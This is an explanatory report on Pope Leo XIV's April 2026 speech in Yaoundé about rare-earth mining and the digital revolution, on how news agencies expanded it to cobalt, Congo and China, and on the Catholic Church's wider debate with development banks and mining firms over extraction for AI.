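# Pope Leo XIV's April 2026 criticism in Cameroon of mining for rare earths and the AI boom

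## What the pope said in Yaoundé and how it was reported

On 17 April 2026 Pope Leo XIV, the American-born head of the Catholic Church, gave an address at the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon. He said that Africa knows the devastation, both to the environment and to society, that comes from "the relentless pursuit of raw materials and rare earths". Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in magnets, electronics and optics. In the next paragraph he turned to artificial intelligence (AI), and near the end to corruption. Reporters combined the three subjects and added others: cobalt, data servers, the war in eastern Congo and Chinese interests in African mining. The speech therefore reached many readers as an attack on the mining behind the AI boom. The Vatican's English text supports only part of that account, though the parts the pope did not say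 could still be true.

Leo gave the address midway through a tour of Algeria, Cameroon, Angola and Equatorial Guinea that ran from 13 to 23 April. That morning he had said Mass for about 120,000 people in Douala, Cameroon's main port, before flying back to Yaoundé. The Catholic bishops of Central Africa founded the university in 1989. In *Pope calls for curbing corruption through education*, O'Reilly (2026) reports that it has more than 8,000 students on over ten campuses, up from 135 students at the start. In *Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing our very relationship*, Mares (2026), the Vatican editor of the Catholic agency OSV News, cites students at the event who put the number at about 5,000, and describes an open-air pavilion in the papal yellow and white. The meeting took place on the Nkolbisson campus, according to Icam, an engineering school with a joint institute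 at the university. The students come from Cameroon, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt.

### The speech

The Holy See Press Office's *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV in Algeria, Cameroon, Angola* (2026) contains the official English text of the speech. Most of it is about a Catholic university's role in searching for truth, relating faith to science and training conscience. Leo first mentions natural resources in passing, when he tells the students that abundant resources are not enough to measure a nation's greatness. He then says that moral standards have eroded in many societies, including Cameroon's, and that people now casually approve of practices they once rejected. He attributes this partly to social change and partly to economic and political pressure.

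He then turns to technology, saying that Christians, and especially young African Catholics, must not fear "new things". The official text puts the phrase in quotation marks, probably to allude to *Rerum novarum* ("Of new things"), Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. He says the university can form "pioneers of a new humanism in the context of the digital revolution". Africa knows the attractions of that revolution well, he says, but also "the darker side", and the clause on raw materials and rare earths appears here. He tells his listeners, "Do not look the other way," and calls looking a service to truth and to humanity. Without this effort of education, he warns, people will mistake passive adaptation for competence and the loss of freedom for progress.

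Leo says nothing more about mining in the speech. He names no mine, company or country, and no mineral apart from rare earths. He proposes no ban, boycott or law. He asks for attention, and for an education that makes attention possible. He blames the "digital revolution", which includes phones, laptops and networks as well as AI.

Leo turns to AI in the next paragraph, saying "This is all the more true" now that AI systems are spreading. On the natural reading, "this" refers to the need for education he has just described, so the spread of AI is a further reason to educate people well. He does not say in that sentence that AI drives the mining, so any causal link between the two is the reader's inference.

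The pope's case against AI is about persuasion and isolation. He says students need technical skill and also a formation that lets them see the economic logic, biases and forms of power behind what they perceive. Digital environments "structured to persuade", he says, make real meetings between people superfluous. By contrast, he describes the students as real people and says creation has "a body, a breath, a life", citing Saint Paul's remark that creation groans and suffers. This is the closest the AI passage comes to discussing land or mining. He says that once simulation becomes the norm, people lose the power to discern, retreat into bubbles and feel threatened by anyone different. "In this way, polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread." He attributes this conflict to people no longer meeting one another and does not connect it with any war over minerals.

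Leo raised corruption much later in the speech, after appealing to students not to emigrate and recounting some of the university's history. Addressing the professors, he asked them to live by the values they teach and to be role models whose integrity forms their students' consciences. He then said, "Africa, indeed, must be freed from the scourge of corruption." He added that young people have to learn this during their student years, from the moral rigour and selflessness of their teachers. Mares reports that the crowd cheered and applauded the line about corruption.

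### The minerals, and two ways of mining them

Leo mentioned one group of minerals, the rare earths, and the news reports mentioned four more. The rare earths are the fifteen elements called lanthanides, plus scandium and yttrium. Some, such as neodymium and dysprosium, go into the strong permanent magnets used in hard drives and electric motors. Most rare earths are not especially scarce in the earth's crust, but they are seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining, and separating them from one another takes many rounds of chemical processing.

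Cobalt is a metal, though not a rare earth, used mainly in rechargeable batteries and heat-resistant alloys. Most of it comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, usually from the same ore as copper. Coltan, short for columbite-tantalite, is an ore of tantalum, a metal used in capacitors, which store and release charge on circuit boards. Copper carries current in wiring, and lithium goes mostly into batteries.

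"Critical minerals" is a political label that can cover all of these. A government calls a mineral critical when it judges it economically essential and at risk of short supply. The lists differ by country and change over time. The European Union added copper to its list in 2023, and the United States did so in 2025. Someone who speaks of critical minerals may therefore mean rare earths, cobalt, or other minerals.

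Mining can also be artisanal or industrial. In artisanal mining, individuals or small groups dig with hand tools or simple machines, often without a licence, and sell what they find to traders. In industrial mining, licensed companies use heavy machinery and processing plants. Artisanal miners sometimes work on ground that a company holds. News reports may use "mining" for either kind, and a remedy designed for one may not help with the other. Complaints about rare earths and complaints about cobalt also concern different mines, mostly in different countries.

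### What AFP added

The cobalt story comes mainly from Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency that supplies reports to newspapers and broadcasters around the world. The Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV ran an early version, *Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel ‘Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence’* (2026). The Kenyan newspaper The Standard ran the same opening sentences under AFP's byline in *Pope condemns use of AI to fuel conflict, fear* (2026).

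AFP quoted the pope's clause on rare earths correctly, then added three sentences of background outside the quotation marks. It wrote that the AI boom relies largely on cobalt "needed to run energy-hungry data servers", while Africa often suffers the environmental, social and human harm caused by mining. It added that competition for Congo's cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan has fuelled three decades of violence in the country's east, and that Congo supplied more than three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, citing the US Geological Survey. Agency reports routinely include such context, and a careful reader can tell it from the pope's words, but a hurried one may not, because the first background sentence directly follows "he added".

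AFP went further with Leo's line on corruption. In the same sentence as the quotation, it described him as "taking aim at a graft-riddled mining industry" in which foreign powers, "China foremost among them", reap Africa's wealth while local people suffer. This is AFP's interpretation, and the official text does not support it. The paragraph containing the line is addressed to professors and mentions neither mining nor any foreign power.

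The view AFP ascribed to Leo is nonetheless close to things he said elsewhere that week. On the same tour he had criticised "neocolonial" powers, and the day after the Yaoundé speech, in the Angolan capital Luanda, he denounced a "logic of extractivism", meaning an economy built on taking raw materials out of a region for the profit of others (France 24, 2026). But AFP's reading is still an inference from the tour as a whole, and AFP attached it to a sentence about teachers setting an example.

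### How the additions became the pope's words

Within hours, a second AFP story, by Clement Melki and Guillaume Gerard, stated the agency's interpretation more strongly. It tied the speech to a now-deleted post by US President Donald Trump, an AI-generated picture that seemed to show him as Jesus. Trump had posted it after attacking Leo for criticising the war with Iran. Hong Kong's public broadcaster published the story, as RTHK's *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post* (2026), at 05:08 on 18 April, which was 22:08 on the 17th in Yaoundé. A longer version from a South African news channel, eNCA's *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post*, says Leo demanded "an end to the corruption of a mining industry" through which foreign powers, again with China listed first, profit at local people's expense. It leaves out Leo's actual words about corruption, so readers can no longer compare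 them with AFP's paraphrase. The second story also called rare earths essential to the growth of AI, whereas the first had linked them to the "digital boom".

Editors then cut and recombined the material. France 24 kept the paragraph on cobalt but left out the one on China and corruption. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post* kept AI and Trump but dropped mining and corruption. The news aggregator Ground News used the same title, and its summary, labelled "Insights by Ground AI", repeated that Leo had demanded an end to corruption in mining. The summary also wrongly placed his warning about AI in Douala, at the Mass attended by 120,000 people.

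*Pope Warns of AI Risks, Mining Impact* (Adeyiga, 2026), written for the broadcaster News Central TV, changes the pope's words the most. It attributes to him the phrase "rare earth minerals, such as cobalt", and reports him saying that these minerals are essential for AI data servers and that global powers and technology companies take the profits. It also says he "specifically" noted that competition for minerals in places like Congo has worsened decades of conflict and corruption. None of this is in the Vatican's English text. It follows AFP's background paragraphs closely enough to suggest that it came from them, but adds the mistake of calling cobalt a rare earth.

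### A different story from AP

The American news agency Associated Press (AP) did not mention minerals, including rare earths and cobalt, in its report that day. *Pope urges Africa's youth to resist dual temptations of migration and corruption*, the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer, opens with those two temptations and mentions AI only in its last paragraphs. Newsday (2026) printed the same text.

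AP quoted the official wording of the pope's line on corruption and related it to Cameroon's politics. President Paul Biya, aged 93, has ruled since 1982 and won an eighth consecutive term in a disputed election in 2025. AP added that 57% of workers aged 18 to 35 have informal jobs and about a third of newly qualified doctors leave the country. It presented corruption as a domestic problem that keeps countries poor and drives their most talented people abroad.

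That framing was also a news agency's choice, though it fits the text better than AFP's does. Earlier in the visit, Leo had told Biya's government that the "chains of corruption" must be broken, and in the university speech he talks about training future leaders and public officials to work honestly. But he names no culprit in the sentence, domestic or foreign, so any claim about whom he blamed for corruption in African mining comes from the reporting.

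The Catholic press mostly treated the speech as being about truth. National Catholic Register's *Pope Tells Catholic University Students in Cameroon to ‘Search for Truth’* (2026) put that theme in its headline. *Leone XIV in Camerun* (Spuntoni, 2026), an Italian account, in effect did the same, quoting the passage on "new things" but leaving out the rare earths. Mares also left them out. The omission is roughly in proportion to the space the pope gave minerals, which was part of one sentence in an address of well over 1,500 words. The brief mention was still deliberate, since "Do not look the other way" is among the most direct lines in the speech.

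### Two doubtful wordings

The official English text and AFP's English report both have "relentless pursuit". Another English phrase for this clause, "frenzied race", has no traceable source, and the other translations give little support for it. The Vatican's Arabic version, Leo XIV's *كلمة قداسة البابا لاون الرابع عشر في اللقاء مع العالم الأكاديمي* (2026), has roughly "constant pursuit", and a Croatian one, Leo XIV's *Susret sa sveučilišnim svijetom* (2026), has something like "greedy search". A footnote to the Arabic text cites a French edition of John Henry Newman's *The Idea of a University*, which hints that the pope's staff drafted the address in French. "Frenzied race" might then be somebody's own translation of a French or Italian phrase, but that is a guess, and the phrase should not appear in quotation marks as the pope's.

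The translations also differ on a second point, which is more important to this subject. The English uses "rare earths", which refers to 17 specific elements and excludes cobalt. The Arabic and Croatian use looser terms, closer to "rare minerals" and "rare metals". If Leo's original was similarly loose, he may have meant a wider range of materials, and cobalt would be less clearly excluded. He did not name cobalt, but "raw materials" in the same clause is broad enough to include it.

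AFP also put near the top of both its stories a sentence that is missing from the posted English text. According to AFP, Leo said that the challenge of AI systems is greater than it appears, because it involves "the gradual replacement of reality by its simulation". The posted text goes straight from Saint Paul's image of creation groaning to "When simulation becomes the norm", which is exactly where the missing sentence would fit. The Croatian version lacks it too, but its translator also dropped the lines about bubbles that follow, so the omission proves little.

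AFP probably did not make the sentence up. Its quotation on corruption reads "Africa needs to be freed", where the official English has "must be freed", so its reporters were working at least partly from something other than the posted translation, either a text in another language or the speech as they heard it. Leo may have added the sentence as he spoke, or the English translator may have left it out. Until someone matches the sentence to a recording or the original text, it is safest to attribute it to AFP, though the account of what he said about mining does not depend on it.

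### Whose claims they are

There are eight claims to test, some from the pope's speech and others that AFP made in its reports. The pope's claims may need qualifying, and AFP's may be right even though he did not make them.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The pursuit of raw materials and rare earths has devastated land and communities in Africa. | The pope |
| That devastation is the dark side of the digital revolution. | The pope |
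| Africa must free itself of corruption. | The pope, with no mention of mining |
| The AI boom depends largely on cobalt, which data servers need. | AFP, via Channels TV |
| Congo supplied more than three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024. | AFP, citing the US Geological Survey |
| Africa often bears the environmental, social and human cost of mining. | AFP, close to the pope's first claim |
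| Competition for cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan has fuelled thirty years of violence in eastern Congo. | AFP |
| Graft riddles African mining, and foreign powers, China above all, take the wealth while local people suffer. | AFP's first story as its reading of the pope; its second, via eNCA, as his demand |

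## The Church's case against the way minerals are taken

In Yaoundé, Leo mentioned minerals in only part of one sentence and gave no argument. Parts of his argument appear in an address he gave in Rome six months before the tour, in three other speeches during it, and in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence that he published on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. He never sets out the whole case in one place, so the account below combines these texts.

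1. God gave the earth's goods to everyone, so an owner may not use them only for the profit of a few.
2. The people who live on the land, and the people who dig it, have the first claim on what happens there.
3. Digital technology needs minerals, and the people who use it seldom see what the mining costs.
4. Everyone who benefits therefore shares responsibility for those costs.

Someone who does not believe in God can still accept most of this, starting from the thought that nobody made the ore.

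### What ownership allows

The Church's case begins with a principle Catholics call the universal destination of goods. In paragraph 65 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV applies it to soil, water, air and natural resources, and says every person has a right to use them, now and in the future. Quoting earlier teaching, he adds that it is against God's plan for the benefits to "accrue solely to a select few". In paragraph 66 he accepts private property but calls it "always subordinate" to this common purpose, and he insists that this is Church doctrine, not just a theological opinion. On this view, an owner is something like a trustee, who manages goods so that they serve other people too.

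A mine can therefore be unjust even if it has a valid licence. The principle applies to governments as well as companies, because in most countries the state owns the minerals underground and grants the right to mine them.

At a Vatican press conference in March 2026, Cardinal Álvaro Ramazzini, a Guatemalan bishop, described what happened after the Canadian company Goldcorp found gold and silver in his former diocese of San Marcos (Holy See Press Office, *Conferenza Stampa per il lancio della Piattaforma di Disinvestimento nell'Ambito Minerario*, 2026). The area was poor, and most of its people were Mam, an indigenous people. Goldcorp bought the land from owners who could not imagine why anyone wanted it, and paid very little compared with what it later earned. It drilled its own wells and used cyanide to process the ore. In return, the area got jobs at legal wages, a small hospital and asphalt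 on part of a road. By Ramazzini's account, the state got 3% of the profits and may never have known how much metal left the country.

Ramazzini said that all this was legal but not just, because the people there ended up as poor as before while shareholders in the United States and Canada gained most. Religion News Service's *Vatican calls for divesting from mining citing harm to poor communities* (2026) gives his conclusion in English: "What is legal does not always correspond to what is just." He opposed the mine, which closed in 2017, and one gold mine in Guatemala cannot show what is typical. But the example illustrates the principle, since his complaint would stand even if the company had obeyed every law.

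When Leo applies the principle to AI, he mostly means goods other than minerals. In paragraph 67 of the encyclical, he extends it to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data, without mentioning ore. In paragraph 109, which doesn't mention ore either, he says the principle means finding ways to give everyone access to technologies and to the education needed to use them.

He had made the connection to minerals a month earlier, on 21 April, before the president and diplomats of Equatorial Guinea. In his Malabo address, *Meeting with the Authorities, Civil Society and the Diplomatic Corps* (2026), Leo XIV says that governments must remove the obstacles to human development, a duty he bases on solidarity and the universal destination of goods. His first example is raw materials. He says that rapid technological change has "accelerated speculation regarding raw materials", and that this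 seems to overshadow the care of creation, the rights of local communities, the dignity of labour and public health.

That is the most explicit link he drew on the tour between technology and extraction, but it is loose. Speculation concerns prices and who acquires rights to a deposit, and both can change without any more mining. Leo blames technological change in general. He had mentioned AI just before, but only as something that even poor people now carry in their pockets while they lack land, food and decent work.

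### Why the people nearest the mine come first

The universal destination of goods does not by itself give local people priority. If the cobalt under a Congolese village is meant for all humanity, then a passenger in Dhaka who would breathe cleaner air on an electric bus also has a claim on it, and a mining minister could cite the principle to justify moving the village.

Leo bases the priority he gives local people on other parts of Catholic teaching. In paragraph 78 of the encyclical, he says that social justice starts with the most vulnerable. In paragraph 70, he sets out subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. In paragraph 83, he writes that development is "not truly human" if it raises consumption for some while shifting burdens onto others, or if it "relegates entire regions to subordinate roles".

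Paragraph 83 comes close to defining extractivism, the word Leo used in Luanda on 18 April. The term comes from Latin American debates, where critics such as the Uruguayan researcher Eduardo Gudynas use it to mean removing large volumes of raw materials, with little processing, mainly for export. As a former bishop in Peru, a major mining country, Leo would have known those debates. In the English text from the Holy See Press Office, he told Angola's leaders that outsiders look to their lands to give or, "more commonly, in order to take". He blamed the "logic of extractivism" for suffering, deaths and social and environmental disasters, and said it sustains a model of development that excludes people but is presented as the only workable one.

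Angola's economy depends chiefly on oil and diamonds, so Leo's speech in Luanda was about a much older pattern than the demand for computer hardware. His criticism there was also less one-sided about foreigners than AFP's reports from Yaoundé might suggest. He said that powerful interests lay claim to the country's riches "even within your own country", and near the end he spoke of forms of slavery that a wealthy elite imposes.

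Two days earlier, on 16 April, he made a different charge in Bamenda, a city in the English-speaking part of Cameroon where separatists and the army have fought for years. In *Meeting for Peace with the Community of Bamenda* (2026), Leo XIV says that those who "rob your land of its resources" generally spend much of the profit on weapons, which sustains an endless cycle of destabilisation and death. If he is right, local people lose both the ore and their safety. He gives no figures and names nobody. Disputes over courts, schools and language set off the war around Bamenda, so the remark probably fits other African conflicts better than this one. In Malabo he said more generally that the exploitation of oil and mineral deposits often drives armed conflict.

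Miners have a claim of their own. At the launch of the encyclical, Léocadie Lushombo, a theological ethicist who sits on the Vatican's development office, said that some miners describe their conditions "as we work in our own grave", according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). Church texts usually mention miners and residents together, as if they wanted the same thing, but their interests often conflict. A man who lives by selling ore from a hand-dug pit needs the pit to stay open, while a farmer downstream may need it to close, and Leo gives no rule for choosing between them.

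### What users do not see

Leo gave his clearest account of the hidden harms before the tour, in Rome on 23 October, in his *Address to Participants in the World Meeting of Popular Movements* (2025), a speech to organisations of poor and excluded people. He observes that those who talk about "new things" such as AI and robotics usually view them from the centre, and he offers to look at them from the periphery instead.

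He says information technology depends on materials that often lie under poor countries, and that many of today's devices would not exist without coltan from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Yet coltan extraction, he says, "depends on paramilitary violence, child labor and the displacement of populations". He also says that great powers and large corporations compete for lithium in a way that threatens the stability of poor states, and that some contractors and politicians boast of promoting coups to get it.

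Leo named Congo and its coltan in the October speech, not in Yaoundé, so that speech is the source for his own words on the subject. He also overstates most there. "Depends on" implies that no pit in Congo could get coltan to market without militias and child labor, and he offers no evidence of how common either is.

Leo XIV returns to the subject in four places in the encyclical and treats it differently each time. In paragraph 101 his concern is environmental. He writes that people who adopt AI quickly and uncritically tend to overlook its impact. Current systems need "enormous amounts of energy and water", add to carbon dioxide emissions and "place heavy demands on natural resources". Larger models need more machines, cables and data centres. The paragraph doesn't mention mines or miners, and its remedy is technology engineered to do less damage.

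In paragraph 109, which is about power, Leo explains what each principle of Catholic social teaching means for AI. He writes that solidarity obliges people to recognise "the hidden, often exploited workers" who sustain algorithmic systems. Read on its own, this phrase most naturally refers to the people who label data and screen violent images for technology companies.

Leo brings miners into his argument in paragraph 173, in Chapter Four. "Nothing in the world of AI is immaterial or magical," he begins, and he traces each quick answer from an AI system back to the energy, natural resources and people behind it. He first describes the data labellers and content moderators, many of them young women on very low pay, and then the "even harsher work" of extracting materials for the devices and microprocessors that AI needs. In some regions, he writes, children and adolescents crush the materials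 that contain rare earths, and their bodies are "scarred, injured and worn down so that computational flow may continue uninterruptedly".

Leo did not make this causal claim in Yaoundé, but he made it in this far more authoritative document. Rare earths are a doubtful example, however, because reports of children breaking ore by hand in Africa mostly concern cobalt, coltan and gold. Most rare earths come from China, where companies extract them with machinery and chemicals. Leo names no country in the paragraph and cites no source for the claim. He may be using "rare earths" loosely, as he may have done in Yaoundé. The National Catholic Reporter's summary broadens the phrase to "minerals and metals" and adds clean energy, which Leo does not mention there, to the technologies that use them.

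Near the end of the paragraph he writes of a chain of exploitation that "remains deliberately hidden", but he does not say who is hiding it. Another possible explanation is that ore passes through so many traders, smelters and component makers that a company at the far end can lose track of it without trying. Users would know equally little either way, but the company would be much more to blame for hiding the chain than for losing track of the ore.

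Leo makes part of his argument by placing this passage in a section on new forms of slavery. Three paragraphs later, in 176, he admits that popes once helped to legitimise slavery and that the Church did not condemn it absolutely until the nineteenth century, and he asks for pardon. In 177 he concludes that people must speak up now if they do not want to apologise again. The comparison with slavery gives the miners' case great weight, but it fits best for forced labourers and for children who have no say. Many adult artisanal miners dig because nothing else nearby pays as well, which is a different kind of injustice and may need a different remedy.

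Paragraph 178, the last of the four places, mentions rare earths only as a metaphor for data. Leo describes a colonialism that takes data instead of land. Outsiders collect health records, genetic maps and population statistics from fragile regions, often in the name of aid or research, and these have become "the new 'rare earths' of power". Whoever holds them can train predictive models, steer investment and decide who gets medicines first. The comparison works only if readers already think of rare earths as something the strong take from the weak, so it shows how Leo sees the minerals trade but is not evidence about that trade. The lines on data also spread more easily than the mining passage they draw on. *"Magnifica humanitas" and the risk of the digital age*, an article from Fides, the Vatican's missionary news agency, quotes them at length and leaves out the children crushing ore.

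### Who is answerable

Leo holds nearly everyone responsible, in different degrees. In paragraph 162 of the encyclical he rejects the idea that an economy should first create wealth and politicians should then share it out. Justice, he writes, "concerns every phase of economic activity, from resource acquisition to financing", and also production and consumption. That rules out a common defence of bad mines, that their taxes will later make up for the harm.

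In paragraph 79, Leo uses John Paul II's phrase "structures of sin" for economic and cultural systems that produce inequality "almost automatically". Leo therefore does not need to assume that anyone meant the harm, since people can join such a system just by buying a phone.

Leo places the heaviest duties on business. In paragraph 179 he asks for more transparent supply chains in the technology industry, "so that no competitive advantage is built upon hidden exploitation", and he asks companies and investors to adopt due diligence, which means checking for abuses such as forced labour before harm occurs. He is gentler with users. He writes in paragraph 75 that solidarity includes a willingness to challenge habits of digital consumption "when they prevent others from living with dignity", and in paragraph 181 he asks citizens for moderation. Sister Maamalifar Poreku, a Ghanaian missionary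 who spoke at the March press conference, argued that religious organisations contradict their faith when they invest in industries that harm people, and called for "financial coherence".

The step from benefit to responsibility is the hardest to defend. A patient whose hospital scan runs on a computer containing Congolese tantalum has benefited from the mine, but few people would hold her responsible for what happened there. Responsibility requires some other connection to the harm, such as having helped cause it through purchases or having the power to stop it. Leo seems to rely on power, though he never says so, since he places the greatest demands on companies that choose suppliers and the smallest on people who type questions into a chatbot. Lushombo said at the launch that the obligation to defend exploited workers "rests with us all", but when a duty is shared that widely, each person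 can easily leave it to the others.

Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, had given another, historical reason for responsibility. In paragraph 51 of *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, he wrote that the global north owes the south an "ecological debt" because rich countries have used far more than their share of the earth's resources over a long time. His mining examples were mercury pollution from gold and sulphur dioxide pollution from copper, left in places that export to industrial countries. Countries owe this debt whether or not today's consumers know anything about the mines.

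Francis said much the same in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, on 31 January 2023. He told foreign powers to take their hands off Congo and Africa, denounced economic colonialism, and said the continent was not a mine for others to strip. Leo's criticism of the "logic of extractivism" closely follows that speech. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's development office, said at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* that its treatment of AI's effects on the environment stands in "profound continuity" with *Laudato Si'*. Leo adds AI to Francis's argument as a cause of the demand for minerals.

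### All mining, or mining on these terms

Leo does not call for an end to mining in any of these texts. A company could in principle address all four of the concerns he raised in Malabo, and a mine that processed its ore locally and shared the proceeds would not be extractivist in the usual sense. In January 2026 he also received more than a dozen mining and energy executives at the Vatican, including the heads of BHP, Vale and Ivanhoe Mines. He pressed them for more ethical ways of extracting resources, according to *Pope Leo XIV urges ethical mining in Vatican talks*, a report on the trade site Mining.com.

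Leo's officials acknowledge that the world needs minerals. Cardinal Fabio Baggio, Czerny's deputy, did so at the March press conference, and added that companies have too often extracted them without listening to local communities or respecting the rights of indigenous peoples. According to Panamá América's *El Vaticano llama a construir una minería responsable como motor de desarrollo* (2026), Czerny went further in July, telling a congress in Costa Rica that responsible mining has a fundamental role in Latin America's development, provided it comes with dialogue, regulation, participation and respect for people and the environment.

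Other Catholics are much less accommodating. The Churches and Mining network (Iglesias y Minería) is an ecumenical group active in twelve Latin American countries. Its coordinator, Father Dario Bossi, told the March press conference that it began in 2013, partly because mining companies wanted the churches to mediate in disputes while many communities wanted allies. The Brazilian bishop Vicente Ferreira, an adviser to the network, called mining the central column supporting the unchecked pursuit of profit, and cited AI as a good example of how much ore the big technology companies consume.

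The January audience upset the Iglesias y Minería network. It took place on the eve of the anniversary of the Brumadinho disaster in Brazil, which killed 272 people at a Vale site, and Vale's chief executive was among the pope's guests. In *For a Samaritan Church that Listens to the Cries of the Poor* (2026), the network said it had learned of the meeting "with great pain and concern" and condemned "predatory extractivist mining" that aims only to turn common goods into money. Two months later, the Vatican hosted the launch of the network's campaign to get church bodies to sell their mining investments. Fortune's *The pope knows Peru's mines firsthand, but a top banker is pleading* (2026), an Associated Press story, credits the campaign to Leo, but Baggio said the network leads it with support from more than 40 institutions.

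Montevecchio and Deneulin's *Approches catholiques de l'exploitation minière* (2025), a guide for bishops and Catholic organisations, falls somewhere between the executives' audience and the network. It is a University of Notre Dame report that the Vatican's development office has put on its website, so it has less authority than papal teaching, although people sometimes call it the Vatican's framework on mining. It grew out of a seminar of African bishops in Accra in 2024 and a year of consultation with Catholics in mining regions. Montevecchio and Deneulin say the Church should start by living alongside affected communities. It can then gather evidence, teach people their legal rights, go to court, campaign for divestment or join non-violent protests, including roadblocks. They name the energy transition, consumer electronics and military expansion as sources of rising demand, but do not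 single out AI.

Leo has not settled two disagreements. One is over whether a community may refuse a mine. Montevecchio and Deneulin want local people to give free, prior and informed consent, which has to include the power to say no. Czerny's reported conditions are dialogue and participation, and a company could meet both and still mine against a community's wishes. In Panama, where politicians are debating whether to reopen mining projects, Bishop Rafael Valdivieso of Chitré leaves the question open. Gómez Ruiz (2026) reports in *Defending land means defending life* that he says people must evaluate "with the utmost responsibility" any activity that could endanger health.

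The other disagreement is about how much to mine. Montevecchio and Deneulin doubt that better-run mines alone would solve the problem. They want Catholics to challenge the myth of unlimited material progress and to take up "happy sobriety", or living with less consumption. Leo leans the same way. He asks for moderation, and in paragraph 106 of the encyclical he says that adopting AI more slowly can at times be an exercise of responsible care. He does not say how much less mining he would like to see, or of which minerals.

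### Trade-offs without prices

An economist would ask about the trade-offs. If a government closes hand-dug pits, children stop crushing ore, but their families lose an income, perhaps the only one. If buyers insist on cleaner mines, metals and batteries become more expensive, which slows the move away from fossil fuels. Leo told the popular movements that the poorest always suffer most from climate disasters, so the delay would hurt people he wants to protect. Ramazzini thinks 3% was too little for Guatemala, but he does not say whether 10% would have been just, or whether the company would have come at that rate.

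Leo replies that the Church has a different job. In Malabo he said that its social teaching contributes to "the formation of consciences" by offering moral criteria, while respecting the autonomy of nations and their governments. He repeated what he had told diplomats in January, that Saint Augustine's *City of God* "does not propose a political program". A bishop has no special knowledge of royalty rates, and on this view he should not claim any.

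Leo XIV gives a better reply in paragraph 84 of the encyclical, where he writes that true progress does not raise the wellbeing of some by "shifting costs onto the most disadvantaged communities". Market prices leave out many of those costs. The price of copper does not include a village's loss of its water unless a court or regulator makes the mining company pay for it. Anyone who compares costs and benefits must first decide whose losses to count, which is a moral decision. The Church can fairly say that it is arguing about that decision.

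That defence applies better to the speeches than to the policies. When Leo asks companies for due diligence, or when his officials host a campaign to sell mining shares, they are recommending particular measures that could harm miners whose buyers go elsewhere. Anyone who recommends such measures should estimate that harm, even if the aim is to raise consciences. Sympathetic Catholics have also noticed the gap between the Church's moral message and its policies. Offenheiser and Slack (2026), in *The Vatican's Moral Voice in the Critical Mineral Era*, see the race for critical minerals as perhaps the clearest case for moral leadership by the Church, and they ask in their subtitle whether the Vatican needs a policy platform for its meetings with mining executives.

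## The case for mining on better terms

Most advocates of more mining accept that much past mining was unjust, but they say governments and companies can now do it better, and that leaving the ore in the ground would keep poor countries poor. Four groups make this case, with different aims. Development banks want projects that raise incomes. Mining companies want permits and peace with nearby communities. African governments want factories as well as mines, and the countries and firms that buy the minerals want supplies that no rival can cut off.

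### The banker at the Vatican

Ilan Goldfajn, the head of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), made the case for mining on better terms to Leo in a private meeting on 19 June 2026. His bank lends in Latin America and the Caribbean, so his examples were not African. *The pope knows Peru’s mines firsthand* (Biller and Winfield, 2026) reports an interview he gave in Rome the day before the meeting. Goldfajn called the demand for minerals "a unique opportunity for the region" and argued that countries could avoid the mistakes of the past. He set conditions on labour, the environment and governance, and he wanted mining countries to keep more of the minerals' value by processing them at home.

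Goldfajn said the bank had "exactly the tools to do that". It has a pipeline of critical mineral projects worth about $4 billion, mostly in Chile, Argentina and Brazil, and three-quarters of that amount is with private companies. A lender can refuse money to a company that won't meet its standards, so Goldfajn has more leverage over a mine than the pope has by giving a speech. But that leverage covers only the projects the bank finances, and a company with other sources of money doesn't need the bank.

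In a speech launching the IDB's minerals programme, Goldfajn said the surge in technology and AI was speeding up demand for energy and critical minerals. AFP drew a similar link in its reports from Yaoundé, but Goldfajn treats it as good news. The bank is more definite about mining than about processing, describing the programme as supporting "not only more mineral extraction, but also possible refining and processing".

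Other development banks take a similar position. On 17 April 2026, the day of the Yaoundé speech, six of them, including the World Bank and the African Development Bank, took part in a G7 session in Washington. In a joint statement (IDB, 2026), they promised to help build supply chains from minerals to manufacturing, to promote jobs and "inclusive economic development".

The Vatican published no account of Goldfajn's meeting, so nobody outside it knows how Leo replied. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Participants in the 'Borgo Laudato Si' Dialogues* (2026) records that he denounced people who plunder the earth for profit the same day, but he was greeting participants in a conference on the environment at Castel Gandolfo, so it would be a mistake to read the remark as his answer to Goldfajn.

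### What the mining companies offer

Leo had met with the mining executives on 24 January, at an event he had helped prepare before he became pope. As a cardinal, he headed the Vatican's commission for Latin America and helped develop the Building Bridges Initiative, a series of talks with bishops, academics, students, unions and businesses. According to Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV meets energy leaders from Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026), the commission first planned the meeting for January 2025, with Pope Francis, but postponed it at the cardinal's request because Francis was ill.

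OPIS, a commodity news and price service, had a reporter at Leo's meeting with mining executives at the Vatican. Its article, *Pope Leo XIV meets executives at the Vatican to discuss ethical mining*, reports that the executives agreed with Leo's call to respect human rights and the environment, and named illegal mining as one of the industry's most serious problems. They said it destroys land, causes conflict and undercuts companies that follow the rules. Patricio Lombardi, whose foundation organised the meeting, added that without minerals there would be no surgical scalpels.

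The executives have a point about illegal mining. A regulator can inspect a licensed company, and villagers can sue it, but a gang dredging a river for gold is hard to trace. But Vale's site at Brumadinho was licensed when its dam collapsed, so illegality does not explain the disaster that did most to turn Brazilian Catholics against the industry. Illegal miners also include both criminals and families who dig by hand because no government has given them a legal place to do it.

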